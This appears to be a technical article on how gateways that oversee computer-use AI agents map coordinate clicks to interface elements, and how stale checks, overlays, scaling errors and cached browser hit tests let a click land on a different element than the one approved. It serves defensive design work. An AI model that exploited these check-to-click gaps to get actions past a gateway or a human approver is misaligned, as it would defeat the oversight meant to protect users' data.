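# Resolving an AI agent's click coordinates to interface elements, and races between the check and the click

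## What a click at a coordinate means, and how its meaning can change

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. A language model that can read images chooses each step, and an ordinary program takes the screenshots and moves the mouse. People use such agents to fill in forms, test websites and work in programs that can't be automated more directly. Many of the agent's clicks specify only a screen position, such as (440, 315), which is 440 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 315 from the top. Such a *coordinate click* doesn't identify a button or link, so its effect depends on what is at that position when the click arrives.

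This makes it harder to put a guard between the agent and the machine. The guard has to determine which interface element the position refers to, and because screens change on their own, a correct answer may be out of date a moment later.

### The agent loop

The large vendors document nearly the same cycle, which Anthropic calls the "agent loop". In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, an application gives Claude a task, and Claude replies with requests such as "take a screenshot" or "left click at [512, 742]". The application carries these out on a machine it controls and returns the results, and the cycle repeats until Claude requests no more actions. Google's *Computer use* describes the same loop for the Gemini models. In OpenAI's guide, a typical reply is to click at x 405, y 157 and then type "penguin".

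A guard has to work out which screen pixel a click refers to before it can look up the element there. Google's models give positions on a 1000 by 1000 grid, whatever the size of the screen, so (450, 120) on a 1440 by 900 screen means the pixel (648, 108). Claude gives positions in pixels of the screenshot, so if the application shrank the screenshot, the application has to scale the coordinates back up. Claude may also leave the coordinate out, in which case the click goes wherever the cursor already is. A guard that skips the scaling or loses track of the cursor will examine the wrong part of the screen and still get a plausible answer.

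Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let the model return several actions in one reply. Only the first action starts from the screen in the screenshot, while the others depend on a guess about what the earlier ones will do. According to Anthropic's documentation, typed text goes into whatever the preceding click focused, so one click on the wrong element spoils the steps after it. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write a script that controls the mouse. There may then be no list of clicks to inspect beforehand, so OpenAI's integration recipes put the permission checks in the functions that the script calls.

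### Why a bare coordinate is impossible to judge

A *gateway* is a component outside the agent that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes. When an agent works through named tools, a request to delete a file contains the word "delete" and the file's name, and the gateway's rules can refer to both. A coordinate click contains only two numbers, and a rule against clicking at a particular pair of coordinates would not be sensible. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual Confused Deputy* that click(450,320) has no meaning without the screenshot, so rules about tool names and arguments have nothing to apply to.

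Google's recent models attach a short statement of intent to each action, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." This helps, but it only gives the gateway the model's interpretation of what is at the point, which may be wrong. Liu and colleagues list three ways that interpretation can differ from the real screen: the model misreads the screenshot, someone tampers with the screenshot before the model receives it, or the screen changes after the screenshot. A model can therefore click the wrong element even when the screen hasn't changed. Querying the live interface for the element at the point exposes this mistake too, provided that the gateway also has the stated intent to compare it with.

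The usual place to look up the element at a coordinate is the *accessibility tree*, a structured description of the interface that programs expose to screen readers and other tools. *HTML Accessibility API Mappings 1.0* (2018), from the web standards body W3C, defines it as a tree of objects in which each node represents an interface element, such as a push button, check box or container. MDN's *Accessibility tree* explains that the browser derives a web page's tree from its internal representation of the page and gives each object a name and a description, among other properties. If a gateway also has each element's position, it can turn (440, 315) into "menu item, Archive", which a rule can refer to.

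There are two ways to translate a point into an element. A *bounding-box search* looks through a saved copy of the tree for the element whose rectangle contains the point. A *hit test* queries the live system for the element at the point. The two often agree, but when rectangles overlap, the answer depends on the *z-order*, the front-to-back order in which windows or elements are stacked. Microsoft Windows ranks windows by their appearance on the screen, with the topmost window first (Microsoft, *SetWindowPos function (winuser.h)*). Since Windows 3.0, a program can also mark a window as "topmost", which keeps it above all ordinary windows (Microsoft, *What’s the difference between HWND_TOP and HWND_TOPMOST?*). An *overlay* is a window or element that lies in front of another and may take its clicks. It doesn't change the rectangles beneath it, so a bounding-box search can return the covered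 button while the click goes to the overlay.

### A menu that moves by one row

Suppose a mail program shows a menu whose rows are 30 pixels tall. "Delete" runs from y 270 to y 300 and "Archive" from y 300 to y 330, and the border between them belongs to "Archive". An agent told to archive a message takes a screenshot, finds "Archive" and aims at the middle of the row, (440, 315).

While the model is still working, a banner 30 pixels tall loads above the menu and pushes everything down. "Delete" now runs from 300 to 330 and "Archive" from 330 to 360, so the click at (440, 315) lands in the middle of "Delete". The coordinate was correct for the screen the model was given, and the mouse clicked at that coordinate.

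Only some movements put the click on "Delete". If the menu moves down by *d* pixels, "Delete" occupies the range from 270 + *d* to 300 + *d*, which contains 315 when *d* is more than 15 and at most 45. With a smaller shift the point is still in "Archive", and with a larger one it is in whatever is above "Delete". Aiming at the middle of a row therefore allows for a shift of half a row, about 15 pixels here, but a banner is usually taller than that.

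The example separates the question of which element is at the point now from whether the same element will be there when the click lands. A hit test answers only the first. Comparing results over time does not correct a faulty lookup method. Suppose a gateway looks up elements by searching their rectangles, and a transparent overlay appears over the menu without moving it. The gateway finds "Archive" both before and after the overlay appears, so it detects no change, but the overlay receives the click.

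### Screenshot, judgment, delivery

Three moments matter for every click that passes through a gateway: when the agent takes its screenshot, when the gateway checks the click, and when the click lands. In an invented example, the agent takes its screenshot at 0 seconds, the gateway reads the accessibility tree at 6 seconds, and the click lands at 8 seconds. What happens to the message depends on when the banner loads.

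| Banner | Row at (440, 315) in the screenshot | Row at the judgment | Row at delivery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never loads | Archive | Archive | Archive | The click archives the message |
| Loads at 3 s | Archive | Delete | Delete | The gateway judges "Delete", which is not what the agent aimed at |
| Loads at 7 s | Archive | Archive | Delete | The gateway approves "Archive" and the click deletes |
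| Loads at 3 s, vanishes at 7 s | Archive | Delete | Archive | The gateway may block a harmless click |

When the banner loads at 3 seconds, the gateway can catch the error because it reads the screen later than the agent did. A rule such as "ask before any deletion" will stop the click. A rule that permits deletions will let it through, and the agent will delete a message it meant to keep, unless the gateway also compares the row with the agent's stated intent. When the banner loads at 7 seconds, no rule helps, however strict, because the gateway correctly judges the screen it read, but the screen changes before the click lands.

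*Check time* is when someone captures the interface state behind a decision, *use time* is when the click takes effect, and the *check-to-click gap* is the interval between them. The agent and the gateway each have a check time, so the example has two gaps, 8 seconds for the agent and 2 seconds for the gateway. The longer gap is realistic enough, since Xu (2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and click on a Linux desktop in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*.

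A fast gateway can still leave a long gap between the check and the click if it judges an old screenshot. Liu and colleagues built a guard that cuts out the part of the screenshot around the click, compares it with stored pictures of permitted and restricted controls, and runs a similar comparison on the model's written reasoning. It blocks the click if either comparison raises an alarm. This takes about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre graphics processor. But if the screenshot sent to the guard with the click is the one the model used to choose it, the guard is checking the screen as it was before the model started reasoning. The gap then includes the model's reasoning time as well as the 14 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues claim that the guard covers misread screens and partly covers tampered ones, but they don't claim that it covers screens that change between the screenshot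 and the click.

The gap between the check and the click is longer when the judge is slow. A policy model, which is a second language model that decides whether a written policy allows the proposed action, can take seconds. The judge can also be a person, and Google's safety system can mark an action as requiring the user's confirmation. Anthropic's documentation recommends that applications that ask for confirmation do so before each action in a batch, rather than once for the whole batch. OpenAI's recipes recommend asking immediately before the risky step, and they list deleting local or cloud data among the steps that always require confirmation. This is good advice, because permission for a whole plan would be even older by the last click. But even when the question comes immediately before the step, the person may take time to read the dialog, think about it, or deal with an interruption.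 If the gateway read the tree before asking, all of that time adds to the gap.

The drawback of the cautious policy is that the clicks that matter most, which the gateway sends to a person, have the oldest approvals when they land.

An obvious response is to check again after the approval. The sample program in OpenAI's guide does a limited version of this. It permits a left click only inside the rectangle of one particular control, and it repeats the test just before sending the click, with the comment that the page "may have changed after approval". The program doesn't check which element is in front, so the test is adequate for a demonstration page with one control but would fail if an overlay covered that control. A *re-check* of this kind moves the check time closer to the click but still leaves a *residual window* between the two.

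### When a change counts as a race

Screens change constantly, and most changes are harmless. A clock ticks over, a picture finishes loading in a corner. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a condition that picks out the dangerous ones. Write *a* for the action, *s_c* for the state of the page at check time and *s_u* for its state at use time. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the *binding* of the action: the concrete element that *a* refers to when one interprets it in state *s*. A race has occurred when

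*s_c* ≠ *s_u* and Bind(*a*, *s_c*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s_u*).

In the menu example, *a* is the click at (440, 315). The state changes between the screenshot and delivery, and the binding of *a* changes from "Archive" to "Delete", so there is a race. A banner of only 10 pixels would still change the state, but the binding would stay "Archive", so there would be no race.

The second half implies the first, because if the same action refers to two different things, the states must differ. The first half is still worth stating because a defence can easily test whether two states differ at all, though this test will stop a great many harmless clicks. Comparing the two bindings is better, but it requires the gateway to have a correct lookup at both moments and some way to tell whether two elements are the same one.

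Jiang and colleagues define check time as the moment of the agent's observation, so testing whether an *approval* has gone stale requires replacing *s_c* with the state that the gateway read. In the table, the banner that loads at 3 seconds creates a race for the agent but not for the gateway. Their definition also lets a binding be a value as well as an element, so a "Buy" button that stays put while the price beside it rises can satisfy their condition. A gateway that checks only whether the button is the same will miss that case.

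Xu's definition for desktops is narrower, requiring an attacker to control the element that finally receives the click. It would not cover a click that deletes a message because an advertisement happened to load late.

### The same race in the file system

Security engineers have for decades called this pattern "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU, and Jiang and colleagues trace it back to files on Unix systems. Suppose a program with high privileges handles a file on behalf of an ordinary user. It first looks up the file by its path name to check who owns it and whether the user may read it. If the check passes, the program opens the same path name. Between these two steps, a user who can change the directory can make the name lead to a different file, for instance by replacing the original entry with a symbolic link, which redirects to another path. The program then uses its high privileges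 to open a file it never checked.

The remedy is to open the file once and then use its file descriptor, a handle on the file object itself, instead of its name. The program examines the file and reads or writes it through that handle, which still refers to the same file even if someone renames or replaces it in the directory. System designers have also combined the check and the use into single operations where they could, so that there is no time between them.

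Like a path name, a coordinate is resolved each time it is used, so the element a click reaches depends on the screen layout when the click arrives. The counterpart of the file descriptor is an *element action*, which activates an element through a reference to it instead of a screen position. An agent that holds a reference to "Archive" can still activate it after the banner moves the menu.

The analogy is good, but it slightly overstates what a reference to an element guarantees. A file handle fixes which file the program has, but someone with write access can still change the text inside. Similarly, a button's label or the price next to it can change while a program holds a reference to the button. The Unix kernel also keeps an open file in existence for as long as a program holds the descriptor, whereas a web page can discard an element and build a new one that looks identical, or reuse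 the old one for a different row.

Merging the check and the click into one operation is harder still. Jiang and colleagues find no standard way for an outside program to pause a web page while it decides what to do. The browser treats an agent as one more source of mouse events, and scripts, timers and network replies keep running while the agent decides. Human users want pages to respond, so they have never had a reason to ask for a way to pause them.

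## Windows UI Automation: asking the system which element is at a point

On Windows, a gateway can translate a coordinate into an element with a single call to UI Automation, the interface through which screen readers and test tools read the controls of other programs. The function ElementFromPoint takes a point on the desktop and returns the element there. For the click at (440, 315) in the mail example, it should return a menu item named "Archive", but whether it does depends largely on how well the mail program's developers implemented support for UI Automation.

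### From the window to the element

Windows first finds the frontmost window at the point, so if a chat window lies over the mail program, the search continues in the chat window. Windows may not be able to identify the element within that window by itself, because a program can draw a hundred list rows inside one window without giving Windows a record of where each row is. UI Automation therefore passes the point to the program's *provider*, the code that describes its controls to accessibility tools.

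According to Microsoft's *IRawElementProviderFragmentRoot::ElementProviderFromPoint method (uiautomationcore.h)*, the provider should return the element that would receive mouse input at the point. A gateway needs exactly this information, but programmers have to implement the rule and can get it wrong. Microsoft's own sample, for a list box, converts the point to the list's coordinates, uses only the vertical position to find the row, and returns that row, or the list itself if there is no row. If a programmer added a small bin icon at the right end of each row and kept this code, the provider would return the row "Message from Anna" for a click on the bin, and the gateway would mistake a deletion for a selection.

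Sometimes the point lies on a part of the window that another toolkit draws, such as a web page inside a desktop program. The provider then returns the element that hosts this part, and the search can continue with the other toolkit's provider.

If the application removes the element before ElementFromPoint returns, the function gives an "element not available" error. Microsoft advises callers to handle this gracefully, for example by trying again. Retrying is enough for a screen reader, but a gateway should also treat the error as a warning that the screen is changing where the agent wants to click, and check the second result from scratch. There is no error if the element disappears a millisecond after the call, or if it moves but still exists.

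### The older call and covered elements

Before UI Automation, Windows had Active Accessibility, which many programs still support. To use its accHitTest method, a tool passes a point to a parent object, such as a menu, and receives the parent's child at that point. If several children overlap there, the tool receives the one that appears on top. But Microsoft's *Navigation Through Hit Testing and Screen Location* warns that the method returns a child even at a point where it isn't visible because a window covers it or the parent clips it.

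This makes sense because the call goes to a single parent, which tracks its own children and doesn't need to track other programs' windows. A gateway that kept a reference to the mail menu and tested (440, 315) against it could receive "Archive" even while a chat window covered the whole menu.

The sample code in Microsoft's *IAccessible::accHitTest method (oleacc.h)* guards against this. It first looks up which window is at the point and returns nothing if the window belongs to something else. Other programmers may leave out this check. Microsoft notes that tools rarely call accHitTest directly and recommends AccessibleObjectFromPoint, which starts from the screen and calls accHitTest internally. A gateway should start every lookup from the screen, even when it already has a reference to the right menu.

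accHitTest does have one advantage over comparing rectangles, which is that it works pixel by pixel. A file shown as a large icon has one rectangle for the picture and another for the name beneath it. The smallest rectangle around both includes some empty space, and clicking there doesn't hit the file.

### Searching saved rectangles

A gateway that has only a saved copy of the tree has to do a bounding-box search. In its simplest form the algorithm has three steps:

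1. Convert the click and all the rectangles to the same coordinate system.
2. Keep every element for which left ≤ *x* < right and top ≤ *y* < bottom.
3. Of these, choose the deepest in the tree, or the one with the smallest area.

The third step is necessary because a point inside a button is also inside the toolbar, the page and the window.

Chromium, the open-source project on which Google Chrome is based, includes a more careful version. The search in Chromium's *browser accessibility* (2012) goes through an element's children from last to first and recursively searches each child whose visible rectangle contains the point. The reverse order is a guess at the z-order, since the programmers assume, without better information, that an element later in the tree is in front of an earlier one. They also prefer a match deeper in the tree to a direct child, because two rows of buttons may have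 overlapping rectangles even though the buttons don't overlap, and a search limited to the first row would miss a button in the other.

Suppose a page has a "Delete" icon of 24 by 24 pixels, and a dialog opens with a "Cancel" button, 120 by 40, that covers the icon. If a click lands where the two overlap, choosing the smallest element that contains the point gives "Delete", although the click will press "Cancel". Choosing the deepest element is also unreliable, because depth depends on how many containers the programmer nested. Chromium's rule gives the right answer if the dialog comes later in the tree, but a page's style sheet can put an earlier element in front of a later one.

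The search can also return the wrong element if it ignores clipping. For example, a scrolling panel might occupy the screen from y = 100 to y = 400, with a "Send" button below it from 400 to 450. A row that has scrolled out of the panel's view may still have a rectangle from 410 to 440, so a click on "Send" at y = 425 also falls inside that hidden row's rectangle. To avoid this, the search has to trim each element's rectangle to the visible part of every panel that contains the element.

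A 100 by 100 pixel square rotated 45 degrees has a bounding box about 141 pixels on each side. The box has twice the area of the square, so half the points in it miss the element. Chromium's *How Chrome Accessibility Works, Part 3* explains that the browser stores each rectangle relative to a container, with an optional matrix for scaling and rotation, so it doesn't have to recalculate every position when the page scrolls. A gateway that saves the rectangles must also save the scroll offsets and matrices to place them correctly on the screen.

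Even in ordinary text, a link that starts in the middle of one line and ends in the middle of the next has a rectangle covering both lines, including words outside the link. The Firefox code in Mozilla's *RemoteAccessible.cpp* therefore tests wrapped text line by line.

### A frame over a button, and a second monitor

In one documented case, the live lookup does worse than the saved rectangles, although it has looked clearly better so far. Microsoft's *Accessibility Issues with WPF Overlay Frame* describes a window built with WPF, a Microsoft toolkit for desktop programs. The window has a button from x 42 to 117 and y 40 to 63. After the button, the layout file declares a Frame, a container for other content, from x 12 to 212 and y 0 to 100. The Frame covers the whole button. At a point on the button, ElementFromPoint returns the Frame, but a real click goes to the button.

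A search for the smallest rectangle would have found the button. The live lookup returns the Frame instead because the Frame comes first, even though the click passes through it. Declaring the Frame before the button fixes this, but only the program's developers can do that. If the button deletes something, a gateway with a rule about deletions will get only "Frame" from the lookup, so the rule won't be triggered. It would be sensible to run both lookups and stop the click when one returns a bare container and the other returns a button inside it.

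Screen scaling produces wrong answers in a more mundane way. At 125% scaling, Windows draws everything a quarter larger, so one *logical* pixel, the unit that some programs work in, is 1.25 *physical* pixels on the screen. If *c* is the coordinate of the monitor's top-left corner and *s* the scale, then

physical = *c* + *s* × (logical − *c*).

Suppose a second monitor has its corner at (1920, 0) in both logical and physical coordinates, and a program reports a point at (2320, 480) in logical pixels. The point is 400 logical pixels to the right of the corner and 480 below it. These offsets convert to 500 and 600 physical pixels, so the point's physical position is (2420, 600). A gateway that passes on (2320, 480) without converting it will examine a spot 100 physical pixels too far left and 120 too high, which is four rows too high in a menu with 30-pixel rows.

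The error is a fifth of the physical distance from the monitor's top left corner, so a quick test near that corner may well pass, but the error grows to about 216 pixels at the bottom of a screen 1080 pixels tall. Multiplying the whole horizontal coordinate by 1.25 is also wrong, because that gives 2900 instead of 2420.

A programmer described a similar problem in *Get the ElementFromPoint (IUIAutomation) from the 2nd scaled monitor* (2021), a thread on Microsoft's support forum. With the main monitor scaled to 100% and a notebook screen to 125%, lookups on the notebook returned elements far above and to the left of the cursor. A Microsoft employee replied that UI Automation doesn't use logical coordinates, and advised the programmer to declare the program aware of scaling and read the cursor's physical position. By the last message, lookups worked for another program's controls but still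 failed for web content in a browser, so a missed coordinate conversion may not be the whole explanation. Setting the notebook to 100% worked, but the programmer found it hard on the eyes. That wouldn't matter to an agent running on its own virtual machine, which could use one screen at 100%.

### Finding a point that hits a given element

Test tools often have to solve the reverse problem of finding a point where a click will land on a known element. The element's centre won't work if something covers it, so *ClickablePoint.cs* in Microsoft's .NET source code tries one point after another. It accepts a point only if a hit test there returns the original element.

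The code first tries the element's centre. If that fails and another program's window covers the whole element, it stops. Otherwise it tries the midpoints of the four edges, then a grid, and finally a diagonal line from the top left towards the bottom right. The diagonal has 10 points if the element's area is below 2,500 square pixels, 18 if it is below 20,000, and 25 otherwise. A square of 100 by 100 pixels gets at most 1 + 4 + 9 + 18 = 32 attempts.

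The grid doesn't work for long, thin elements, because the code derives the horizontal spacing from the height and the vertical spacing from the width. For a menu row of 200 by 20 pixels, the first line of the grid would be 50 pixels below the top of the row, so the grid contains no points and 23 attempts remain. If the only uncovered part of the row were a strip 90 pixels wide and 8 tall in the bottom-left corner, all 23 points would miss it. The programmers accept such misses and say in a comment that a longer search isn't always worth the time. A miss is harmless for a gateway, since the tool only reports that it found no point.

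A second file with the same name, *ClickablePoint.cs*, calculates the clickable point for older kinds of windows. It takes the element's rectangle, removes the parts covered by windows in front of it, and returns the middle of the first remaining piece. It ignores covering windows that let clicks pass through, but it tests for this only at each covering window's centre. A window that lets clicks through in the middle but catches them at the edges would count as fully transparent, and the calculated point could lie under an edge. The result still needs a hit test before use.

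### Browsers that answer from a stored copy

For web pages, even a live lookup may return old information. Chromium runs each page in a *render process*, separate from the process that draws the browser window and replies to accessibility tools. Only the render process can accurately determine what is at a point. But on some platforms the accessibility call requires an immediate answer, and waiting for the render process could freeze the browser or leave the two processes waiting for each other indefinitely.

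Chromium's documentation describes the compromise, in which the browser answers the first query with the result of the bounding-box search described above. Meanwhile, it requests an accurate result from the render process and stores the element and its rectangle when they arrive. If the next query falls inside that rectangle, the browser returns the stored element.

This suits a person moving a mouse, because the movement produces dozens of queries a second. dmazzoni (2016), who introduced it in *Implement caching asynchronous accessibility hit testing*, reported that the result is occasionally wrong at the first pixel of an object and right one or two pixels later. According to a comment in Chromium's *hit testing browsertest*, the first query at each point in the test should fail. A gateway that makes one query per click gets that first, approximate answer unless something queried the same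 area earlier.

Repeated queries can return an outdated result. Chromium's *Implement caching asynchronous accessibility hit testing*, from 2016, has the browser check that the stored element still exists, but not that it is still in the same place. Suppose the mail menu is a web page, and the gateway has queried (440, 315) often enough for the browser to store "Archive" and its rectangle. The banner then moves the menu down by one row, and the gateway makes its re-check. The point is still inside the stored rectangle and "Archive" still exists, so the browser returns "Archive", even though "Delete" is now there. The re-check also prompts the browser to request a fresh result, but only the next query can receive it.

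A gateway could discard the first answer, wait briefly and query again. But a busy render process may take longer than expected, and waiting lengthens the gap between the check and the click. Testing inside the page, as the browser-automation tool Playwright does, avoids this store.

Firefox instead uses a stored list of the elements in view, ordered from front to back, which was released in Firefox 103. The browser returns the first element in the list that contains the point, so the z-order is correct as of when the page last sent the list. In Jamie's *Implement CTW hit testing*, the developers also considered a live query limited to about 100 milliseconds and Chromium's method, which they consider inaccurate for complex layouts. Mozilla's tests confirm that an overlay that doesn't receive mouse input doesn't hide the button beneath it, so Firefox handles the web counterpart of the WPF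 case correctly.

The list can still be out of date. Firefox's code skips elements removed since the page sent the list, and one of Mozilla's tests repeats its query until the stored data give the right answer. The list's order has also been wrong. Mozilla's *[CTW] Better fix for Gmail hit testing issue (bug 1801756)* fixed a bug that placed containers ahead of some of their own contents, so that a lookup could return the container. Until Mozilla fixed another bug in Firefox 111, the browser could keep using an element's old stored rectangle after a page moved the element by changing its position in the style sheet.

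Firefox also returns invisible text on purpose in one case. Some websites hide a link's visible wording from accessibility tools and supply other text, clipped to a single pixel, for screen readers. Mozilla's tests check that a lookup on the visible words returns the invisible text. This helps blind users, but the text a gateway checks may then differ from what the agent read in the screenshot, and the website's author controls both.

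### The same lookup on macOS and Linux

macOS has a close equivalent of ElementFromPoint called AXUIElementCopyElementAtPosition. As TeamDev's *AXUIElement*, the documentation of a Java version, explains, the function follows the z-order of the windows and returns an element from the topmost window at the point. Within a program, according to Apple, the hit test returns the deepest element in the accessibility hierarchy that contains the point. A gateway can therefore work much as it does on Windows, and it depends on the program's developers in the same way.

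AT-SPI, the Linux accessibility interface, doesn't cover the whole desktop by itself. According to GNOME's *Supporting accessible mouse events*, on X11, the older Linux display system, the screen reader Orca uses a separate library to find the window under the mouse, then queries AT-SPI for the object inside it. A reply in GNOME's *Widget under the cursor* says that the toolkit-side call returns only a direct child, so a tool has to repeat it until there are no more children. It adds that a desktop-wide lookup depends on window stacking, which the accessibility toolkit doesn't track.

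No part of Orca's method works on Wayland, the newer display system. Each Wayland window has its own coordinates, with (0, 0) at its top-left corner, and a developer at OpenJDK (2026), the open-source Java project, reports that a program cannot find out where its window is on the desktop. A screenshot of the whole desktop therefore uses different coordinates from the accessibility tree, and there is no official way to convert between them.

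In GNOME's *[WAYLAND] Need fix or new API for generated mouse clicks to work*, Orca asks for an object's position on the desktop, receives its position in the window, and clicks there as if it were a desktop position. With a small demo window in the middle of the screen and the mail program Thunderbird maximised behind it, the click lands on Thunderbird. For example, if a window's corner is at (600, 300) on the desktop, a control at (50, 80) in that window is at (650, 380) on the desktop. A click at (50, 80) on the desktop would hit whatever is near the top left of the screen instead.

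Window coordinates don't always work either. In GNOME's *a11y*, a user queries a demo program built with GTK4, a common Linux toolkit, at window position (50, 50) and gets no element, although an object is there.

Cua, a company that makes software for computer-use agents, works around these limits in its driver. Cua's *Linux and Wayland* explains that GTK4 reports every control's screen position as (0, 0) but gives correct positions within the window. The driver adds the window's position, which it gets from a small extension running inside the GNOME desktop, where that position is available. Wayland also discards artificial mouse events, so the driver can't deliver the click. Instead, it searches the controls' rectangles for the element at the agent's coordinate and performs an element action on it.

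The smallest-rectangle rule failed in Cua's driver on GTK4 buttons. GTK4 puts a label with a slightly smaller rectangle inside every button, so the search kept choosing the label. Activating the label reported success but did nothing. The driver now prefers the smallest element that is a real control and falls back on labels only if there is nothing else.

This design helps a gateway because the driver activates the same element that the search finds, so the gateway can judge the element that will receive the action. But a control's size and role don't show whether something is in front of it. If a dialog covers a "Delete" button, a driver using this kind of search could activate the button through the dialog, which a mouse click could not do.

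### Elements that aren't in the tree

All of these methods assume that the agent's target has a node in the accessibility tree. A target on a web page may not have one if it is painted on a *canvas*, an area in which a script draws pixels directly. An online drawing program may use a canvas for its whole work area, including buttons that the browser has no record of. According to Microsoft's *Hit Testing*, an element that can't have children returns itself for any point in its content area. A canvas without accessible contents gives a similar result, so the lookup returns "canvas" for both a painted "Save" button and a painted "Delete" button.

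A re-check can also miss changes inside a canvas. If the script redraws the canvas with "Delete" in place of "Save", comparing the elements before and after shows the same canvas in the same position. Under Jiang and colleagues' condition, the binding hasn't changed, unless it is defined in terms of what the canvas shows.

A remote desktop creates the same problem on a larger scale. Its window shows pictures of another computer's screen, and the local accessibility tree normally ends at the window. The missing tree is on the other computer, so it is better to do the lookup there if the gateway's operator can install software on it.

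A web page can divide an image into clickable regions with an *image map*, and Mozilla's tests check that Firefox returns the individual region. On macOS, according to the documentation for Hammerspoon's *hs.axuielement*, a tool can reach only the objects that an application's developers make available. A developer on Apple's forum found that some non-native programs expose their elements only after a tool sets extra attributes, and that a few do so only once the VoiceOver screen reader starts. A gateway's operator should therefore test each program beforehand with accessibility support switched on.

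When the lookup still returns only a canvas, a window or an unnamed container, a gateway should treat the click as unresolved rather than harmless. It can compare the pixels around the point with pictures of permitted controls, as the guard by Liu and colleagues does, or refer the click to a person. Blocking every such click would be simpler but would make an agent useless in a drawing program.

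## Playwright: testing whether an element will receive the click

On a web page, a gateway can find the element at a click's coordinates without relying on the accessibility tree. The browser finds the element under the pointer for every mouse click, and it lets page scripts and debugging tools run the same search. Playwright, Microsoft's tool for controlling browsers in automated tests, uses this search to avoid clicking the wrong element, and it checks again while the browser delivers the click. A gateway can't use the whole method unchanged, because Playwright starts with a known element, such as the "Archive" button, and looks for a point on it, while a gateway starts with the point.

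### How a browser finds the element

A script can call elementFromPoint with a position measured from the top-left corner of the *viewport*, the visible part of the page, to get the frontmost element there that can receive the pointer. elementsFromPoint returns all such elements, ordered from front to back. For an ordinary button, the list also includes every element that contains the button, down to the root element of the page.

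A style sheet can change the front-to-back order of elements by giving them a number called a *z-index*. The browser compares these numbers only within a *stacking context*, a group of elements that it stacks as a unit. A label with z-index 9999 in a group with z-index 1 is therefore behind everything in a neighbouring group with z-index 2. A gateway that sorts elements by z-index will get this order wrong, so it should leave the sorting to the browser.

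An element's visibility doesn't determine whether it receives clicks. An element with an opacity of 0 is completely transparent but still receives them, while "pointer-events: none" leaves an element visible but lets clicks pass through to whatever is behind it. The *cssom-view* tests in WPT, the test suite that browser makers share, include an overlay with this setting. The root element is an exception. In another WPT test, the root is set to ignore the pointer, but elementFromPoint must return it anyway. A gateway that receives the root element should therefore take it to mean only that nothing more specific was found at that point.

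The list from elementsFromPoint can be wrong even when the single element from elementFromPoint is right. WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari, paints a page in several passes, and a code change made elementsFromPoint miss elements that belonged to different passes. Woodrow (2023) explains in *REGRESSION(r262728): elementsFromPoint misses elements if they are in different paint passes* that WebKit had begun to record a result only if it hit a layer in the current pass. This works for finding one layer, but elementsFromPoint has to collect elements from all layers. A tool that used the list to look for overlays could have missed one.

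WebKit's developers fixed the bug two days after the report, but left another one open, in which WebKit returns elements arranged in 3D in painting order instead of order of depth. According to Playwright's *Commit Graph*, Playwright's developers had worked around an elementsFromPoint bug in WebKit four weeks earlier. They don't describe the bug there, so it may have been a different one.

### Components and frames

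Web developers can put the inside of a component, such as a date picker, in a *shadow tree*, a separate tree of elements attached to one element of the page, the host. When a script calls elementFromPoint on the page and the point falls on an element inside the shadow tree, the browser returns the host instead. Niwa's *Shadow DOM and CSSOM View* tests this behaviour. A gateway that makes only this call gets the date picker's host, whichever day is at the click coordinates. To find the day, it has to repeat the call on the shadow tree, and then on the shadow tree of any nested component at that point. Ordinary page scripts can't enter a shadow tree that its developer has marked as closed, but debugging tools can.

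Browsers also differ in how they handle a point on text. Niwa (2022) reports that WebKit looks for the text's parent in the combined tree of page and components, whereas the engines of Chrome and Firefox find the parent element first and then adjust the result for the shadow tree. If a page passes the word "Delete" to a component as its label, a lookup inside the component may return a container in one browser and the host in another. Operators should test a gateway's rules in the browser the agent will use.

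An *iframe* is an element that shows a second page inside the first, for example a payment form in a shop. Both elementFromPoint and elementsFromPoint return the iframe itself but no elements inside it. If the two pages have the same origin, meaning the same protocol, host and port, the script can repeat the call inside the frame. Otherwise the browser blocks access, and the script can tell that the click will land in the payment form but not whether it will hit "Pay" or "Cancel".

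The Chrome DevTools Protocol, which debugging tools use to control Chrome, has a similar call named DOM.getNodeForLocation. It returns the ID of one node and isn't subject to the rule about origins. It can normally look into frames that run in the same process as the page. But desktop Chrome usually runs a frame from another site in a separate process, which the call can't reach, so the gateway has to open a debugging session for that frame and repeat the lookup there. Accessibility lookups also have to work across processes. A test on WebKit Bugzilla checks that they return the right element from a frame in another process, and the log shows a build where the output differed from the expected result.

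Each step into a frame also requires converting the coordinates. Suppose an iframe's top-left corner is at (100, 200) and it has a 4-pixel border. The point (440, 315) on the page is then (336, 111) in the frame. If the frame also has 100 pixels of padding at the top, the correct point is (336, 11). Playwright ignored such padding until December 2022. One of its tests now uses a frame with 100 pixels of padding and blocks 100 pixels tall, so ignoring the padding would put the check exactly one block off.

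### Four checks before the click

According to *Auto-waiting*, Playwright waits until an element is visible, stable, enabled and able to receive the click. If this doesn't happen within the time limit, the click fails.

Playwright counts an element as visible if its rectangle isn't empty and its style doesn't hide it. An element with opacity 0 passes, which matches how browsers handle clicks but means that a person or an agent may not be able to see a "visible" element. To decide whether an element is enabled, Playwright checks only the "disabled" property of buttons, text fields and selection lists. If a developer builds a button from a plain container and only colours it grey to show that it's disabled, Playwright treats it as enabled.

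An element must keep the same rectangle for two consecutive animation frames to count as stable. The frames are about 17 milliseconds apart on a screen that refreshes 60 times a second. This check catches a menu that is sliding into place, but not one that is about to move. Playwright's *Supported click scenarios*, written before Playwright had a check during delivery, gives the example of a button whose three-second animation pauses between 25% and 50% of the way through, which is 0.75 seconds or about 45 frames. Playwright could treat the button as stable, click during the pause and hit the wrong element without detecting the error. The menu in the mail example would also pass, because it stays still until the banner loads.

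For the last check, Playwright picks a point on the element and tests whether the element would receive a click there. If a dialog is fading out in front of a button, Playwright waits until the dialog is gone. If an overlay never goes away, the click fails with a message naming the element in the way. Of Playwright's checks, this one matters most to a gateway, but Playwright doesn't run it for every action. Before filling in a text field, Playwright checks that the field is visible, enabled and editable, but not whether another element covers it, since Playwright reaches the field through a reference.

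### Forced clicks and intercepted clicks

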